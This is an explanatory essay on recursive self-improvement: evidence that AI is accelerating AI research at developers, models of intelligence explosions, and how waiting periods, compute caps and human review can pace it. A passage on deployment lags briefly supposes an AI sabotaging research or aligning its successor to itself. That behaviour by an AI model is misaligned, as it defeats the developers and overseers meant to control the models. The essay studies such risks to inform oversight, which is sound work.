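# Incentives for AI Developers to Control the Timing and Path of Recursive Self-Improvement

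## What is recursive self-improvement, and has it begun?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next ones. It is "full" when it needs no human work. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in a 1965 essay, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", so long as it was docile enough to explain how people could control it.

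I. J. Good started from a machine that already beats people at everything, and he assumed that each better design would make the next one come easily. Either assumption could be wrong. The AI systems of 2026 are far ahead of people at some parts of AI research and behind at others, and improvements may get harder to find faster than the systems get better at finding them. The modern term "recursive self-improvement" therefore also covers slow, partial improvement with people working throughout. An intelligence explosion occurs if recursive self-improvement makes AI progress speed up sharply.

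Some researchers want a stricter definition. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI agents, distinguishes the thing that changes from the "improver", which proposes, tests and selects the changes. The survey writes this as X(k+1) = I(k)(X(k); Φ(k)), where the improver I uses feedback Φ to turn version k of a target X into the next version. A chess program that trains on its own games gets stronger this way without getting any better at training chess programs. The process becomes recursive only when I also improves. At an AI company, the improver is more or less the company's researchers, their tools and their computers, so the test is whether each new model makes the company better at making models.

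Recursive self-improvement can be measured by how much of the work people still do. When AI is an assistant, people do the research and hand over pieces of it, as programmers did in 2023 when they copied short snippets from a chatbot into a text editor. In automated research under human direction, AI systems write the code and run the experiments, while people choose the problems and judge the results. In a full loop, an AI system designs and trains its successor without needing people. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Clark meant a system that would make a better version of itself, on its own, when someone told it to.

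### Which parts of the work AI does

A new model begins with research ideas. Engineers turn the ideas into code, and small experiments show which ones deserve a larger trial. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns from a very large body of data. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on tasks and gets a reward for success. This turns a text predictor into a model that can solve science problems or write software. The company then uses the model internally, often before or without releasing it to the public. This last stage, called internal deployment, can contribute to the next model because the staff who get early access include those building it.

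Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is the most detailed public account of AI's share in AI development. Clark and Marina Favaro published it in June 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm for AI's effects on society. Anthropic has an interest in the figures it reports, and they describe models that newer ones have since surpassed.

Coding is the part of AI development where AI does the most. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the programming agent Claude Code was released. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark concede that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code. The share of lines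 has much the same weakness, because some lines matter far more than others. Success rates are a bit more informative. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another Claude judged whether the sessions succeeded. Human review has become a bottleneck because engineers cannot read code as fast as the models write it.

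Anthropic measures progress on experiments by giving every model it releases the same test. Claude must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. According to a footnote, the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code had, and it does not estimate how much faster real training runs would go. The results are still useful for comparing models because the task stayed the same.

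Claude has also run a research project from start to finish. The project tested whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the fraction recovered of the performance gap between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The project is among the purest published cases of automated research under human direction, but the problem suited automation unusually well because a single number could measure progress.

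Judgement about what to try next is harder to measure. Anthropic picked out 129 moments where a researcher had taken a detour, from real sessions between January and March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Proposals from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

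The selection favors the models, as Favaro and Clark acknowledge, because in every one of these moments the human had room to do better. Anthropic therefore ran the same test on 127 other moments in which the researcher's next move was already strong. The models' proposals won only about 20% of the time there, so the judge evidently does not just prefer proposals from models. If the two samples represent weak and strong human decisions in general, a model that wins 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would beat the researcher overall only if more than about two thirds of the researcher's decisions were weak (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.50). Few good researchers make weak decisions that often. The test does support a trend, with the models' win rate in the original sample rising from 51% to 64% in five months.

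In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI on the same kinds of projects. Favaro and Clark expect that the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought hard about the biases involved. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown that such answers tend to be badly calibrated.

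### Whether progress has sped up

The evidence so far concerns how much work AI does, but a company could have AI write most of its code and still advance no faster than before. Sceptics made this point when the Anthropic Institute's article came out. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said that more AI-written code points to a helpful technology and not to "a great leap". "Maybe things will speed up; maybe it won't", he said. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote on social media that the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train". The article's timing did not ease suspicion, because Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public days earlier, after a funding round that valued it at close to $1 trillion.

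Answering Giansiracusa's objection requires a measure of the pace of improvement. One candidate is the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR measured this length at about four minutes in March 2024, about 90 minutes a year later, and about twelve hours a year after that. Anthropic estimates that it has recently doubled every four months, compared with every seven months before. This measure tracks what models can do but doesn't explain why they improved.

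METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times that rate. For eleven weeks from August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, interviewed some fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

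The published part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview and an unchanged pace otherwise. The newer internal models do not fit that pattern.

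METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, and thinks other factors probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers spoke of "signs of life".

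Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The stated reason was that the material could speed up other developers. That may well be true, which would suggest that Anthropic considers the methods valuable. But the 80% is still the judgement of a few people who saw evidence that no one else can check. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted use of internal systems or unreleased models.

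Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report, where Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

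In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a doubled pace of progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Ajeya Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. Capability grows through more computing power and through better algorithms. If each used to supply one unit of progress a year, and computing power still does, then doubling the total from two units to four requires algorithmic progress to triple. After allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that it has sped up two to three times. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two count equally and experiments get no extra computing power, output grows with the square root of labour, so doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra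 settles on roughly ten times, because the easy discoveries are made first, and observes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the equal weights are an assumption and the twelve is a self-report of the kind that METR distrusts.

### Other explanations

METR's reading is most open to challenge on timing. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (short posts, begun in 2024) that the Epoch index already showed the pace doubling in 2024. That speed-up was in OpenAI's models and came with "reasoning" models, which were trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, likewise dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models on three of the four measures it examined. Anthropic's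 models showed a speed-up of about the same size, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. So perhaps Anthropic simply got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

This explanation is quite plausible for the start of the acceleration. METR accepts that other factors may have contributed in late 2025, and Anthropic said that the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview came from human research. The disagreement is about what has kept up the pace since then, and METR's reasons on that point are redacted. A second acceleration at a company that had already had its boost from reasoning would be harder to explain this way.

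OpenAI's data may show a recent acceleration in AI progress. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

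This is a striking break, but its cause is uncertain. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of computing power available. This mundane explanation should be the default. Such a catch-up would produce a steep stretch that ends once the backlog runs out, whereas if AI is behind the break, the steep stretch should continue. As of December 2026, it is too early to tell.

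Loss also measures only part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes this gap largely to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026, but two broader capability indexes did not. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The seven-fold figure is therefore not an estimate of how much faster AI as a whole is improving.

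Recursive self-improvement has begun in the loose sense, at least at Anthropic, where AI systems do a large part of the work of building their successors. It has probably also begun in the stricter sense used by Liu and colleagues, which requires the improver itself to improve, but the case for this depends on METR's judgement of evidence that the public cannot see. The full loop has not begun. People still set the direction of research, and the most important parts of training still need them.

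People also still decide how the loop runs. A developer chooses when to start the next pretraining run, whether its researchers may use a new model as soon as it exists, how much computing power goes to capabilities research (making models more capable rather than safer), and how much of the AI's work a person must check. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", a warning that would be pointless if the company had no say. Its control is incomplete, because rivals can move first and Anthropic has made its own willingness to pause depend on proof that others have paused too. Within those limits, a developer can start the loop, slow it down or steer it toward one kind of research over another, and stands to gain or lose money, safety and its place in the race by doing so.

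## How much control does a developer have over its timing?

A developer can decide how much it puts into reaching a given level of AI ability and how soon each new model joins the work, but it cannot pick the date on which its AI reaches that level. Larsen and Dean (2026) observe in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a real slowdown must either cut an input, such as computing power or labour, or add a safeguard that makes the company use its inputs less efficiently. Any promise to go slower can be tested by checking whether it would do either. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that produced most of this section's estimates of how much time a slowdown would gain.

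### The levers

A developer's most visible means of control is the start date of pretraining. Moving it changes when the next large model exists, but research on algorithms, data and reinforcement learning can continue in the meantime. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), he names advances outside pretraining as one weakness of this proposal.

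The share of computing power that goes to capabilities research has a broader effect, because it supports the experiments, the training runs and the AI systems that do the research. Larsen and Dean illustrate this with a company that uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In this model, expanding safety research delays later capabilities if the extra computing power comes from capabilities research. A company can double its computing power for safety research without that delay by taking the extra from customers.

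A developer can also restrict which models do capabilities research, which lowers the quality of the AI labour but not the quantity. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest letting companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months ago or earlier. The restriction would also postpone the point at which an AI could sabotage research or align the next model to itself. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, call this kind of restriction a lag, because the permitted capability level rises as newer models become old enough to use. Under a freeze, the company instead picks a capability level and uses no model above it for AI research.

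Anthropic has adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day waiting period that starts when a model finishes training. The rule, quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, applies to each model that advances the frontier of capabilities. It bars using the new model only for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety researchers can use the new model from the first day, and capabilities researchers still have the old one.

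The number of human approvals affects how long each round of research takes. Suppose AI agents run 40 experiments one after another and a person has to approve each one. If each approval takes six hours, the approvals add ten days. If each approval covers ten experiments and still takes six hours, they add one day. Nobody outside the company would notice the difference, but it could easily matter as much as a publicly announced delay.

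### How progress feeds on itself

A lever's effect depends on how strongly AI progress feeds back into itself. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate this with a toy example in which AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The ideas in two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

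With the easy ideas gone, the next doubling needs more papers. If it needs six, two researchers writing one paper a month each take three months. If the one after that needs 18, four researchers take four and a half months, and progress slows. If the second doubling needs only three papers, however, two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if the pattern holds, every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months, including two months for the first (2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8). Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice the work of the last.

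Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson summarize this with the returns parameter r, the number of times AI software doubles in quality for each doubling of cumulative research effort. One doubling of software then requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the previous one. Twice as many AI researchers are available to do that work, so the time it takes changes by

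2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

With r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. With r = 1, the doubling time stays the same, which is ordinary exponential growth. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If the first doubling takes one month and r = 2, the next three take about 22, 15 and 11 days, and the whole infinite series takes 3.4 months. If r = 0.5, the next three take two, four and eight months.

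A fizzle can still be fast. Eth and Davidson calculate that with r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. They thought this might roughly match the yearly progress of the best systems in 2025, which also benefited from better hardware and more spending.

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a type of software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson rely mostly on analyses by Epoch AI. The median estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson also allow for gains that these figures miss, such as improvements made after pretraining, and their best guess for r is about 1 to 4.

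They then cut this to about 0.5 to 2, because the historical figures come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from having more chips to experiment on. With hardware held fixed, they put the chance of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone at 30% to 60%.

The final range for the returns parameter, r, runs from a clear fizzle to a clear explosion, so in practice nobody knows whether r is above or below 1. The range depends heavily on judgement calls. Allowances for two kinds of missing gains could each raise r by up to a factor of two, and the cut for fixed hardware is about as large.

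A developer has little direct influence over r, which mostly reflects how hard the remaining problems are, but it does control the scale of the effort. If research output is proportional to computing power and a developer permanently halves its computing power, every doubling takes twice as long. With r = 2, the infinite series of doublings then takes 6.8 months instead of 3.4, but each doubling still takes 0.71 times as long as the last.

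### Why generation time matters

The calculation with r treats progress as continuous, with every improvement taking effect as soon as someone finds it. In reality, a company has to train a new model, or at least modify an old one, before an improvement can help with the next. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, accounts for these delays in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He calls the time needed to complete the loop once the "generation time". If Tₙ is the generation time of the nth loop, the first n loops take T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ, and each adds some amount to capability.

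Capability has a vertical asymptote if it passes every finite level before some fixed date. Ord proves that this happens if and only if capability grows without bound as the loops continue and the generation times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.

The reason is simple. If no loop can ever be shorter than, say, one day, then only finitely many loops fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite, however large the steps. Shrinking towards zero isn't enough either. Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to one, which allows an asymptote. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, and the asymptote never comes. (Ord uses the letter r for something else, the exponent in dA/dt = kA^r. Eth and Davidson's r corresponds to an exponent of 2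 − 1/r in that equation, so both quantities pass 1 together.)

Eth and Davidson had seen part of this problem. They point out that the training runs add up to a finite total if each takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before. Starting from two months, the total is eight months if each run takes 75% as long as the last, and 20 months if each takes 90% as long. Ord accepts the arithmetic but doubts that anyone could keep shortening the runs. The loops that feed AI progress take anywhere from seconds to decades. Rewriting the software around a model takes seconds, pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The fast loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, and on their own they would probably stop producing gains.

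He therefore expects generation time to reach a minimum. He finds it quite plausible that progress will begin as an exponential at human speed, then become faster than exponential as AI takes over the research and generation time falls. Once generation time reaches its minimum, growth would settle into a much steeper exponential and eventually level off.

Ord is probably right that no physical process can keep halving its own duration, but as he says himself, this is limited comfort. If AI made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would arrive every year, even with no asymptote and no change in the shape of the curve. The result is most useful to a developer for identifying generation time as a quantity to control. A compulsory wait sets a minimum generation time, and a wait of any length would rule out an asymptote if no improvement could get around it.

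### What a fixed wait does

Suppose a developer takes 180 days to get from one generation of AI to the next, and a 14-day waiting period adds its full length to that time. The next generation then takes 194 days, and the pace drops by about 7% (180 ÷ 194 ≈ 0.93). If a generation takes only 14 days, the same wait makes it 28 days and halves the pace. In general, a wait of w days multiplies the pace by T ÷ (T + w), where T is the number of days a generation takes without the wait.

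| Generation time without a wait | Pace lost to a 14-day wait | Pace lost to a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 7% | 25% |
| 60 days | 19% | 50% |
| 14 days | 50% | 81% |
| 3 days | 82% | 95% |

A fixed wait therefore has little effect while progress is slow, but it slows a developer greatly if the time between generations falls sharply. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared such a wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A cap on computing power instead slows progress by about the same proportion at any speed. On the merits, elifland and romeo would combine the two, using the cap for an immediate slowdown and the wait for its long-term benefits.

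The percentages in the table are upper limits because they assume that research stops during the wait, whereas the staff and the older models keep working. If the previous model does research at 80% of the new one's speed, it completes 11.2 days' worth of the new model's work in a 14-day wait, and the developer loses only 2.8 days. A 14-day generation then takes 16.8 days, and the pace falls by 17% instead of 50%. For a 180-day generation, the pace falls by 1.5%.

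How much a wait slows research therefore depends on how much better each model is at research than the one before. If the new model is five times as fast as the old one, a 14-day wait loses 11.2 days of research, and a loop that would otherwise take 14 days slows by 44%. Such jumps would be expected in an intelligence explosion, so the wait would slow research most when delay was most needed. Even then, the total delay would be short. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who finds the 14-day rule hopelessly inadequate, supposes that AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level, and six full waits add up to 84 days.

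### How much delay the levers buy

Researchers at the AI Futures Project included several of these levers in a simulation of AI progress. Anthropic has decided to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimate from the simulation that this pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Eli Lifland adds that the figure is probably slightly too low.

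Two or three days is about 6% of six weeks, so in the simulation the company makes up nearly all the lost time. This result depends mostly on the assumption that research continues. Staff and existing models go on testing ideas during the six weeks, and the training run that starts in January uses a better recipe than the one that would have started in November. The group's definition of its milestones probably contributes too. In its model, coding is automated at a certain level of "effective compute", which is training computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). If dangerous capabilities also arrive at a certain level of effective compute, everything researchers learn during the delay brings them closer.

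The estimate also holds only if the delayed model would not have been a much better researcher than the current one. If the next stage of research couldn't proceed without the new model, the delay would set research back by nearly the full six weeks. Anthropic reported a jump in research ability between its models of late 2025 and spring 2026, so that possibility deserves more weight than a median of two to three days suggests.

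*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the same delay "very substantial". He measures it against the race between the leading American companies, which are rarely more than a few months apart. The two judgements are compatible, because a six-week delay can set back a company's next model by six weeks and still hardly change the date at which AI becomes dangerous.

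The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the simulation, provided that the developer maintains it throughout the takeoff. Lifland reports a median delay of about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and about four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends as a legal requirement, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. As in the worked example above, they explain that the effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back.

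A cap on computing power has the largest effect. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. The company in their example starts at 64%, so the cap would cut its share by more than three quarters. The resulting slowdown depends on how much AI researchers get in each other's way. Economists often model this by assuming that research output grows with labour raised to some power λ, which is at most 1. The cut would leave research at less than a quarter of its previous pace if λ is 1, and at about half if λ is 0.5.

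All of these delay estimates come from one group's modelling. Dewi Gould and J Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement with Lifland is not an independent check. The group's forecasts also moved a lot after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Before it, the group's most bullish member gave even odds that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. Afterwards, all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). A model whose dates can shift by a year or more on one piece of evidence cannot reliably distinguish a two-day delay from a ten-day one.

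The order of the levers is more reliable than the numbers, because only a very different picture of AI research would reverse it. Delaying one training run leaves nearly all research running. A wait repeatedly holds back the best researcher for a while. A cap takes resources away from all capabilities research every day it is in force.

### Limits outside the developer's control

A developer has far more power to slow the loop down than to speed it up. Parrack (2026) notes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that more computing power means more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel, but a company can't get chips that nobody has made yet. Electricity is a similar constraint, since power stations and grid connections take years to build. In the short run, a developer that wants to go faster can only move computing power from one use to another, and one that already uses 64%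 of it for capabilities research could not double that share.

Slow experiments may be a tighter limit. Eth and Davidson consider whether better algorithms come mainly from running more and larger experiments. If so, a large number of AI researchers sharing the same chips would mostly be waiting to use them. Eth and Davidson list several ways around this. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and AI researchers could design experiments more carefully and stop the unpromising ones early. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its computing power.

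Eth and Davidson acknowledge a weakness in these workarounds. If useful experiments need models close to the frontier in size, they will require more computing power as the frontier advances, and efficiency gains may only offset that increase. Whether past breakthroughs depended on growth in computing power is still an open question, and much of the disagreement over r stems from it.

Developers have partial control over how long training takes. The largest pretraining runs can take months, but a developer can use efficiency gains to finish sooner. In Eth and Davidson's example, a company whose training becomes 30 times as efficient could cut the run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful model. If progress became very fast, they expect companies to prefer short runs, because a model that took months to train would be out of date when it was finished.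 Generation time would then fall because developers chose to shorten it, and a developer that wanted a slower loop could keep its runs long.

Human review limits the pace more as the rest of the work speeds up. Suppose a generation takes 100 days, with 95 spent on work that AI can do and five on human judgement. If AI does its part 20 times as fast, the generation takes 9.75 days (4.75 + 5), and human judgement takes up more than half of that time. However fast the AI becomes, the generation still takes at least five days.

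One reply is that staff will move to the tasks that still need people. Eth and Davidson note that if AI takes over 95% of the tasks, the same staff can put 20 times as much effort into the remaining 5%. This works for code review, which a company can divide among many engineers, but much less well for deciding whether a new model is safe to use, because the reviewers may need to consider all the evidence together and wait for test results.

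A developer can remove this limit, unlike a shortage of chips, whenever it likes by letting the AI proceed without review. The temptation to do so grows as the loop speeds up. Dropping the five days of human judgement saves only 5% of the time in the 100-day generation, but it roughly doubles the pace in the 9.75-day generation. The developer's freedom to keep the review also depends on how close its rivals are.

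### Is there a moment of decision?

In the essay that Lifland discusses, Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum and objects to how people often speak of "starting" it, as if a developer could flip a switch. Companies have been at the mundane end of that spectrum for years, using models to write code that filters data. A developer moves from there towards the full loop through many small decisions, such as giving agents access to more of the codebase or reviewing only a sample of their work.

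Because small steps compound, ten changes that each make research 7% faster almost double its pace (1.07^10 ≈ 1.97), which is about the acceleration that METR estimates for Anthropic. No one would call any one of those changes the start of an intelligence explosion. Each could pass an internal review on its own merits, since companies are supposed to look for 7% gains in productivity.

Measurement is unlikely to reveal a starting point either. Ord shows that whether growth runs to an asymptote depends on the whole future relation between capability and progress, and any stretch of data covers only part of it. Suppose a measure of AI ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If that pattern continued, the measure would never reach an asymptote, even though the first months look like the beginning of an explosion. Ord adds that the available measurements are noisy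 and that small differences near the borderline lead to very different futures. He suggests that governments require frontier developers to report their generation times, which are at least easier to observe than r.

The process isn't entirely gradual, however, because some steps happen on a particular day, such as starting a pretraining run or first using a new model to build the next one. More importantly, some small decisions have larger effects than others. Removing the five days of human review, for example, hardly matters early on but doubles the pace later. If a developer removes one approval after another, the last few removals will have most of the effect, and by then it will have a long record of removing approvals without visible harm.

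A developer therefore has some control over timing, but it exercises that control through a series of decisions rather than a single decision to begin. The later decisions matter far more than the earlier ones. If the developer compares each step only with the one before, it could reach full recursive self-improvement without ever having considered whether to do so.

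## When would a developer with no rivals start?

Suppose a developer has no competitors and can choose a single date on which full recursive self-improvement begins. Real developers reach that point through many small steps, but assuming a single date makes it easier to see how much each reason for waiting matters. The result also gives a baseline for judging how much rivals change the decision.

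### What a developer gains by waiting

Waiting delays the profits, cures or prestige that AI would bring, but it gives safety researchers time to fix problems, and the developer may learn how dangerous starting would be. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of being able to decide later, with more information. Option value matters most when a decision is irreversible, and starting could be, because the developer may be unable to stop afterwards.

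*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing. Some facts about a technology emerge with time, while others appear only when someone scales it up. Waiting delays the technology's benefits, but scaling up may reveal a danger too late, because in the paper's model nobody can scale the technology back down.

The more a developer would lose in a disaster, the more reason it has to wait for a safety test. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a design has an unfixable flaw that would cause a disaster, and a perfect test will reveal in a year whether it does. Success is worth 1 today and about 0.9 in a year. A developer that waits will start only if the design is sound, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the developer would lose nothing in a disaster except the gain, starting now is worth 0.8, and it should not wait, because a warning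 would not save it from any further loss. If it would also lose an amount L, starting now is worth only 0.8 − 0.2L, and waiting is better once L exceeds about 0.4.

### The timing rule

If researchers can reduce the risk as well as learn about it, even a developer with nothing to lose may want to wait, because a safer start makes the gain more likely. The best time to start then depends on how fast the risk falls and how fast the gain shrinks during the wait.

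Let the gain from success be 1. It shrinks at a yearly rate k, the cost of delay, so success after t years is worth e^(−kt) today. Let the chance of disaster be p(t) = 0.2e^(−t) if the developer starts after t years. That is 20% now, 7.4% after one year and 2.7% after two. In a disaster the developer misses the gain and also loses L, measured in multiples of the gain. The expected value of starting after t years is

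V(t) = e^(−kt)[(1 − p) − Lp] = e^(−kt)[1 − (1 + L)p].

Waiting slightly longer postpones everything in the square brackets, at a yearly cost of k[1 − (1 + L)p]. It also lowers the risk. Because p falls at a yearly rate equal to its own size, this adds (1 + L)p a year. The developer should wait as long as the benefit exceeds the cost and start when the two are equal:

(1 + L)p = k[1 − (1 + L)p], which gives p = k ÷ [(1 + L)(1 + k)].

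Replacing p with 0.2e^(−t) and solving for t gives the best wait:

t = ln[0.2(1 + L)(1 + k) ÷ k].

If the result is negative, the developer should start at once. With k = 0.1 and L = 0, the best wait is ln 2.2, or about 0.8 years, and the risk at the start is 9.1%. Setting L = 10 to represent harm to everyone raises the best wait to ln 24.2, or about 3.2 years, and lowers the risk at the start to 0.8%. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured p(t) and the values of k and L are round figures.

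### Whose losses count

A company cannot lose more than it is worth, however much harm it does to others, so it will start earlier than society would want. In this example, it starts about two years and five months too early. If the company starts on the date that is best for itself, when the risk is 9.1%, the expected value to a society with L = 10 is 1 − 11 × 0.091, or about zero, which is no better than if nobody ever built the technology. If the company waited the full 3.2 years, the expected value to society would be 0.66.

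The company also has little reason to insist on even the short wait it prefers. Starting at once is worth 0.80 to the company, and starting on the best date for the company is worth 0.84. A small change in its circumstances could easily eliminate that difference.

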